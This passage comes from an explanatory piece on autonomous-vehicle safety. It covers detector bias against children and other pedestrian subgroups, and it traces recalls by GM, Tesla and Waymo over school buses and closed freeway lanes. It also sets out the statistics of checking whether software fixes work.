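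The language model's crash types agreed with the companies' own coded entries only 74% of the time. Its errors make the single-vehicle result look weaker than it is. There are no coded entries to check the turning result against, but the model would have had to miss more than half of all turning crashes to produce that result by mistake. A cruder count based on recorded turning movements mostly agreed with it, but not when Jang reweighted the human crashes, so the turning result is less certain than the single-vehicle one.

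An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which Jang discusses, matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. It found fewer automated-vehicle crashes in most situations, but 5.25 times as many at dawn and dusk and about twice as many while turning, which suggests a possible weakness in those conditions. The data included both driver assistance and driverless operation, so the supervising drivers may partly explain the results.

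None of this would expose the fault in the worked example. The federal crash types describe how vehicles collide, and Jang's version puts pedestrians, cyclists and animals into one category. There is no type for standing water or a school bus. The companies' descriptions may not include such details either, because they leave things out. In 512 crashes the company's form named a police agency, but at least 237 of the descriptions did not mention the police. The wording can also affect which vehicle appears to have struck the other. In 26 crashes the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model, using the company's account, classified only 7 that way.

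### Pedestrians whom detectors miss

Fairness researchers have looked for subgroups among pedestrians since at least 2019, when *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern) compared eight detectors on people with lighter and darker skin. When a detection counted only if its box overlapped the person's true outline by three-quarters, the detectors' average precision, a score that combines missed people and false alarms, was 67.1% for lighter skin and 55.9% for darker skin. When an overlap of one half was enough, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors found darker-skinned people about as often as lighter-skinned people but placed the box less accurately.

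Wilson and colleagues had only 100 darker-skinned people in their test data and calculated that the score for that group could be off by 17 points. They would have needed about 4,000 people in that group to confirm a true gap of 5 points.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. The first version of their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people, by 7.52 percentage points. The final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, replaced that result with a 0.44-point gap in the other direction, with miss rates of 29.71% for darker skin and 30.15% for lighter skin.

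All eight detectors missed children more often than adults in every data set, with two exceptions that could be due to chance.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% |
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% |
| Average of all eight | 23.75% | 43.89% |

The two most accurate detectors missed children five times as often as adults. Children made up only 3% of the pedestrians, so the average miss rate for everyone was about 24.3%, barely above the adults' rate. A gap between groups can also stay hidden until the results are split by a second factor, such as time of day. The detectors missed men and women almost equally by day, but at night they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men.

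Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. Even if this explains the gap, the gap can still cause harm. A child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres looks as tall as a 1.76-metre adult at 32 metres. If a detector needs a person to reach that apparent height, it detects the child 12 metres later than the adult, which at 30 mph leaves the car about 0.9 seconds less to respond.

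*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample and different subgroups, testing eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, people with their legs together and people with straight arms. The side-view misses are the most worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually seen from the side. Hidden legs also led to more misses. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight, a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 8.8 percentage points at a typical confidence setting, where its overall miss rate was 8.14%.

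With so many pedestrians, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. If a detector misses 10.0% of one group of 100,000 and 10.3% of another, *p* is about 0.03. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report a measure of size that does not grow with the sample:

*h* = 2 × (arcsin √*p*₁ − arcsin √*p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. In this example *h* is 0.01. For the average miss rates of children and adults in the earlier study it is 0.43.

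The age gap in newer systems is still hard to measure because standard data sets do not record age (*LTV-YOLO*, 2026). Research in 2026 has also moved from whether software detects a person to what it does next. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, wrote 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross and asked four language models whether the car should stop. They then added one detail about the person and asked again. Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not given, 61% of women and 10% of people described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and nearly everyone else. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, with differences of around half a percentage point.

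Qwen-3 may have inferred that a paralysed person could not be about to step into the road. That would be a misreading rather than a prejudice, but the car would still not stop. However, three of the four models are small, none was trained for driving, and all were given sentences rather than a view of a street. The study therefore provides little evidence about cars now in service, but it is a reason to test any language model that helps a car decide when to yield.

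The detectors in the other studies are research models that, unlike a robotaxi, use single camera images. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and a total that low limits how much harm any subgroup can be suffering. If children were a tenth of the pedestrians human drivers would have injured, that would be about nine crashes, so Waymo's cars could not have done worse than human drivers even if all seven of their crashes involved a child. They could still have done worse with a group that makes up 1% of those pedestrians, because human drivers would have had about one such crash and Waymo's cars could have had three or four.

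### Lower total harm and new victims

In the worked example, human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over 100 million miles, and the software would have 54. The software prevents about 349 crashes in ordinary conditions and causes 3 extra ones in the rare condition. People disagree about whether preventing the 349 crashes makes the 3 extra ones acceptable.

*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 post on the blog Schneier on Security, presents two sides of this argument. A neurosurgeon writing in the *New York Times* had called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough". Doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. More than 39,000 Americans had died on the roads in the previous year, so on this view every month of delay also harms people. If the fleet in the example drives 2 million miles a month, keeping it off the road for a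 month to search for hidden faults results in about 7 additional injury crashes and avoids 0.06 in the rare condition.

A co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence* counters that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths, and that a drug company could not excuse them by saying that people die of cancer anyway. Several readers of the blog objected that patients die in cancer trials all the time, and that what matters is whether more of them die with the drug than without it.

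The readers are right about how trials work, but a road worker in reflective strips, unlike a patient in a trial, has not agreed to take part. A lower total does not help the worker if the car cannot detect the strips. Defenders of driverless cars can answer that no pedestrian agreed to drunk or distracted drivers either. That is true, and since every car on the road puts strangers at risk, consent alone cannot decide the question.

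A more useful question is whether anyone ends up worse off. Suppose a share *f* of the traffic a person meets involves the rare condition, and that the person's risk follows the crash rates in the example. The software makes that person less safe than human drivers would if

0.5 × (1 − *f*) + 20 × *f* > 4,

which happens when *f* is above about 18%. An ordinary pedestrian is nowhere near that and gains from the software. A road worker who spends every night shift in reflective strips could be well above it. The 3 extra crashes are then not spread thinly over people who also share in the benefit, because a few people carry most of the added risk, and their clothing or their job is what puts them there.

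One reader of Schneier on Security cited a rule from Germany's 2017 ethics report on automated driving that forbids those who create mobility risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. The rule covers what a car does when an accident is unavoidable. Extending it to unknown faults would ban nearly every machine, but it fits better when a developer knows of a fault and keeps the cars on the road.

Another reader questioned the comparison with present-day drivers, because stricter licensing and lower speed limits would also save lives. If a city would otherwise have taken those steps, or if passengers would otherwise have taken a train, the example's figure of 400 crashes is too high and the benefit is smaller. This weakens the argument based on total harm but does not defeat it, because few places are taking such steps quickly.

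Once someone has found the rare condition, much of the conflict disappears. If the cars avoid it and people drive those miles instead, the combined rate is 0.507 per million miles, lower than before, and nobody is worse off than with human drivers. Reducing total harm is a reason to keep the fleet on the road, but not a reason to leave a known fault in place. The decision is harder when nobody has found the fault. Total harm is still lower if the fleet keeps driving, but the people who may be harmed as a result cannot object, because neither they nor the company knows who they are.

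## Detecting defects after release and checking the fixes

Faults that testing missed are usually discovered through incidents on the road. Someone has to report an incident, notice that others have the same cause, find that cause, fix it and check that the fix works. Any step can take days or years.

General Motors took about a decade to deal with a fault in a simple mechanical part. In several of its small cars from the 2000s, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew about the stalling by 2005, but the company treated it as an inconvenience rather than a danger. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number. Newer cars no longer had the problem, and GM's investigators, who believed that old and new cars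 had the same switch, could not work out why. An engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in one of the cars found the difference by comparing the switches. GM began its recall in February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

A company that makes driving software can repeat both mistakes by classing a dangerous behaviour as a minor traffic offence and fixing it in a routine update that nobody outside the company knows about.

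### What companies have to report

NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in June 2021 to learn about such problems sooner. Under the terms that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a crash within five days if its system was driving within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies must report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

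On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

A company does not have to report that its car drove past a stopped school bus, however close the children were, if the car did not crash. NHTSA's investigators have to ask for such cases. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, the agency requested video of incidents that fell under the crash-reporting order and, separately, of those that did not.

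Waiting for a crash to reveal a defect can take a long time. Suppose a fault makes a fleet pass ten stopped school buses a month, and one in a thousand of these violations ends in a collision. On average, the first collision would come after about 100 months and 1,000 violations.

Requiring a report of every traffic violation would have drawbacks too. Some violations are sensible, such as crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, and thousands of reports like that could make the serious ones hard to find. A company that searched hard for its own violations would also look worse than one that didn't. NHTSA could avoid most of these problems by requiring reports of only a few serious violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane. A 2024 California law instead lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

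### Tesla's crashes with emergency vehicles

On 22 January 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot ran into a fire engine parked on a freeway in Culver City, California. Similar crashes followed in other states, mostly after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares or cones. Five had happened by the end of January 2020. When NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 August 2021, it knew of 11 crashes, which had injured 17 people and killed one.

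More than half of the time between the first crash and the eventual recall passed before the defect investigation opened. The crashes were scattered across the country, so a local police force usually saw only one and might not have known whether Autopilot was on. The NTSB did investigate the Culver City crash, and in 2019 it blamed both the driver's inattention and a design that allowed it. But companies had no general duty to report crashes involving driver assistance until the 2021 order, issued only six weeks before the defect investigation.

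In September 2021 Tesla sent its cars an update to help them detect flashing emergency lights at night. Tesla did not file a recall, and NHTSA wrote the next month to ask why. Without a recall, there may be no public record of what was wrong or which cars have been fixed. GM caused a similar problem when it changed a faulty ignition switch without changing the part number.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but the remedy added more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver. These changes might prevent crashes without making the software better at detecting a fire engine.

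In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a review of the recall. It had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Without knowing how many miles the updated cars had driven, nobody can tell from that number whether the crash rate had fallen. NHTSA was also concerned that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it.

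### Waymo's school bus violations

Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes one case in Atlanta on 22 September. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then crossed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side.

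Waymo says the first event it has linked to the August release happened on the same day. It told NHTSA that it found that event by monitoring its own fleet, and described a car that slowed to 5 mph rather than stopping, so it may have been a different car. The public learned of the problem from the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV, which broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus that month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

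NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report. The agency had a record of only one incident, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been others.

Waymo's engineers noticed in October that the cars were passing school buses more often, and they traced the behaviour to the August release. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next scheduled release. It sent out a separate update between 5 and 17 November, which stopped the cars from prioritising getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it. By then the company had received 12 citations related to the fault.

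Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend service. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

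The district reported five violations in November that came after Waymo had told it about software updates. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the update took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. The slow rollout cannot explain another violation on 1 December, which the district described to Reuters and appears in techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*.

Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them had received the update more than three weeks earlier, so the recall didn't repair any vehicles, but it put the defect on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

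| Stage | Tesla and emergency vehicles | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|
| First known incident to NHTSA investigation | 43 months | 25 days |
| Investigation to recall | 28 months | 54 days |
| Recall to NHTSA's review of it | 4 months | 11 months |

Outsiders noticed within weeks that Waymo cars were passing stopped school buses, because anyone can see it happen. In one of the Austin incidents, the bus had cameras for recording such violations, and the school district kept a list of incidents. A witness to a Tesla crash, by contrast, could not tell whether Autopilot was on. Other faults are even harder to see. For example, if a car were slow to detect road workers wearing reflective strips, there might be nothing to film until it hit a worker.

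#### Remote staff and the January incidents

*Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (Campus Safety, 6 January 2026) reported that the Austin school district had counted 20 such incidents. On 12 January, a remote assistance agent wrongly told a waiting car that the bus ahead had no active signals. On 14 January, the district reported another violation, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB is investigating these incidents and intends to issue safety recommendations.

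The fault in the August release and the mistake on 12 January need different repairs. With the August release, the software wrongly decided to move. On 12 January, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus and drove on only after the agent's answer, so changing how the software predicts other vehicles' intentions would not have helped. Waymo could instead give its agents better video or require a second opinion. It could also program the car to stay put while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent says, though a car might then get stuck behind a bus with a broken arm.

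Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them while the Waymo car was standing still. This supports Waymo's choice to compare its cars with human drivers, but it doesn't show whether the cars do better overall. That would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many its cars had encountered.

The agency also asked Waymo to explain the decision behind each violation. If video of the car's planned path was not enough to interpret its behaviour, Waymo had to add views of what the software had perceived and planned. For a network with hidden rules, even those views may show what the car was about to do without explaining why.

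#### NHTSA's review of the fix

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. A query is a review of whether a recall worked, and it can lead to a new or larger recall. Claims Journal reported that the agency will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The agency has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

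A fix can reduce incidents even if most of them happen after it, because the period after the fix may be much longer than the period before. For example, if there were 20 violations in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the 40 school weeks after it, 60% came after the update, but the weekly rate fell by 70%, from 2.5 to 0.75. If the number of cars also grew, the rate per encounter fell further.

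But even in this favourable example, the cars kept passing school buses nearly every week after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The real number of later violations may also be substantial. The 19 cases in Austin had been recorded by 24 November 2025, so most of them probably happened before the update was complete. If NHTSA included them in its count, it must know of a similar number that happened afterwards.

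Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have solved a problem that the November 2025 update did not. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because someone has to record a violation and decide to issue a citation. Few school buses also run during the summer holidays, which fell in the middle of that period.

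### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second recall of this kind began with incidents at roadworks in Phoenix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company reported that one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active roadworks. According to Waymo, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

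Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. NHTSA still described the remedy as under development in its 17 June acknowledgement, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), although Waymo had begun updating cars on 16 June. Waymo started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

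Waymo's remedy improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. It also added better information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

The June recall did not end the incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury. The June recall describes 13 incidents over 38 days, and the new one 11 over 40 days. This suggests little improvement, but the two periods may not be comparable, because nobody has published how many closures the cars met in either one, and freeway restrictions were in force for part of the spring.

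On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The department pointed to three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and to another that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

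Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents" but also stopped freeway service in its other markets. Potter dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, but the last three incidents in the recall happened on 9 November. These may be separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong.

The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy. For now, Waymo keeps the cars off freeways. Unlike the June recall, it includes the sixth generation of the driving system as well as the fifth. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo filed another recall at the same time for intersections where a person directs traffic. Its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo had already sent out an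 update for that fault.

### Why a fix can fail

Engineers design a fix around known incidents, but the next incident may differ in a way that affects how the software responds. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on a ramp, and in the Bay Area they drove through gaps in a row of cones. Better recognition of ramp signs would not prevent the second error. A person would call both "entering a closed lane", but a network may have no single rule that matches that phrase. Similarly, after KataGo's developers added examples of the ring trick to its training, new attackers won with variations on the trick.

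The company may also repair the wrong thing. Waymo's account of the Bay Area incidents leaves open whether the software failed to recognise the cones, in which case it needs better perception, or recognised them but judged another hazard to be worse, in which case better perception would change nothing. Waymo sensibly addressed both possibilities, but doing so makes it harder to learn which part failed when cars entered closed lanes again.

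#### Repairs with side effects

A fix can also break something that used to work. Suppose a stopped car moves out of the way if the software estimates at least a 50% chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle. Beside a school bus, the software wrongly estimates 70%, and the car drives off. Raising the threshold to 90% prevents this mistake. But when the car really is blocking an ambulance and the software estimates 80%, the car now stays where it is.

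The developer could raise the threshold only for school buses. The ambulance then gets through, but the repair works only if the software recognises the bus. The old behaviour returns if the bus is unusual or half hidden by a lorry.

Retraining a network has side effects for a different reason. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so a change made for one can affect the others. The one-weight steering network from earlier sections steers by 4 degrees per metre of drift, which is right for a dry road, but it should steer by 1 on ice. If its developers retrain it only on ice, with the same step size as before, the weight falls to about 2.5 after 14 steps. The car then still steers too sharply on ice and also steers too weakly on dry roads. Larger networks can more easily learn a different response for each situation, but only if the retraining data includes the old situations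 as well as the new one.

Developers guard against this with regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new software. This is difficult because so many things could go wrong. If an update has a 1% chance of breaking each of 200 behaviours, and these chances are independent, the probability that it breaks none of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Any behaviour that the tests leave out can fail unnoticed. In Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, a change to prediction disturbed an older feature for yielding to buses.

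### How many clean encounters are enough

After a fix, a tester can count how often the cars meet the condition and how often they get it wrong. As with miles without a death, *n* independent encounters without a violation give a 95% upper bound on *p*, the violation rate per encounter:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that cars pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses. The tester can also plan a longer test that allows one or two violations, which gives a good fix a better chance of passing.

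| Violations allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |

Even a fix twice as good as the standard would usually fail each of these tests. A fix with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the shortest test about 74% of the time. As with mileage, the tester has to choose the test's length in advance.

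This takes longer for rarer conditions. A fleet that meets 200 stopped school buses every school day will reach 3,000 encounters in three weeks, but one that meets ten closed freeway lanes a day will need 300 days to reach the same number. Waymo resumed freeway service nine days after it began installing the June update, so it must have relied mostly on other evidence, such as simulation and track tests.

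A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too lenient. A fleet with 200 encounters a day would have 36,000 over a 180-day school year, and would pass 36 buses if it just met that standard. To show that the fleet passes fewer than one bus a year, the tester would need about 108,000 encounters without passing a bus, which would take three school years, and the software would change many times in that period.

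#### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and similar. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May were hardly independent. If several cars meet the same row of cones on the same night, the tester learns little more than from one car. A thousand trips past one well-marked closure are also poor evidence of how the cars will handle a badly marked one.

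A fix can also work in most encounters and fail in one kind. In Atlanta the car approached the bus from a side street. If 2% of encounters happen that way, a test with 3,000 encounters includes 60 of them. If the car commits no violations in those 60, the upper bound on its violation rate for side streets is 3/60, or 5%, which is fifty times the rate the tester set out to rule out. The tester would need 150,000 encounters in ordinary traffic to get 3,000 from side streets, so it makes more sense to stage the side-street encounters.

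The tester must also be able to detect the violations. Suppose the company's monitoring catches only half of them, perhaps because software that fails to recognise a bus also fails to log the encounter. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ, and the tester needs 6,000 encounters instead of 3,000. To make this correction, the tester must know what share of violations the monitoring misses. Comparing the company's log with video from the buses' own cameras would give that share for some places.

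Because real encounters accumulate slowly, engineers also run the new software on sensor recordings from past incidents. Success is not very informative if they used all the recordings to develop the fix, so they could set some aside. With 20 recorded violations, they might develop the fix using 12 and keep 8 for the final check. If the software passes all 8, its failure rate could still be as high as about 31%, since software that fails that often would have a roughly 5% chance of passing them all (0.69⁸). But even one failure would show that the fix is too narrow. Engineers can then vary each recording by moving the cones, hiding part of the bus or changing the car's approach.

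### One update for every car

Software updates can reach cars much faster than mechanical repairs. GM had to contact owners, supply new switches and wait for people to visit a dealer. Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them in days or even hours. Waymo told NHTSA that on 20 April 2026 one of its unoccupied cars came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Every affected vehicle had new weather restrictions and updated maps by the end of that day, according to the agency's acknowledgement of the recall. The school bus update took 12 days to reach 3,067 cars. Each update corrected every affected car, whereas a ticket for passing a school bus teaches at most the driver who gets it.

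The same system can spread a mistake just as fast. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on 18 May. If seven people had been driving, some of them would probably have stayed out. Shared software can also fail all over a city at once. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stopping at intersections during a power cut.

Companies limit this risk by giving an update to a few cars first. This exposes fewer people to a new fault, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. For example, if an update makes cars pass 1 in 500 stopped school buses, and the whole fleet meets 200 buses each school day, the fault would appear on average once every 2.5 school days across the fleet. If only a tenth of the cars had the update, it would appear about once every 25 school days.

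| Share of fleet with the update | Bus encounters in ten school days | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 4% |
| 10% | 200 | 33% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 98% |

A trial on a tenth of the fleet would miss the fault two times out of three. Waymo may have missed the fault in its August 2025 release this way. The release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the first violation Waymo knows of came after that.

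A company could keep some cars on the old version for longer and compare the two groups in the same weeks and on the same streets. This makes a new fault easier to recognise, because roadworks and school holidays affect both groups equally, but it also delays the benefit of a good update. If the old version turns out to be safer, the company can reinstall it. In its December 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked whether changed components were interchangeable with earlier versions. Reinstalling an old version also restores its faults, so it doesn't fix a fault that both versions share, as may be the case with closed lanes.

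Shared updates are a net advantage if the company detects faults quickly and can tell whether its repairs work. Waymo's record is mixed on detecting faults and poor on checking repairs. It found the cause of the school bus behaviour within about a month, but violations continued after the update, and the June repair for closed lanes also failed.

Restricting where or when the cars drive is a safer first response than new code, because it does not depend on engineers having found the right cause. Waymo did this for floods and freeways. The Austin district asked for a similar restriction during school travel times, and Waymo refused. The company could defend that decision if its cars passed fewer buses than the human drivers who would have replaced them. Waymo claimed in December 2025 that they did, but it has not published the number of encounters, so others cannot check.
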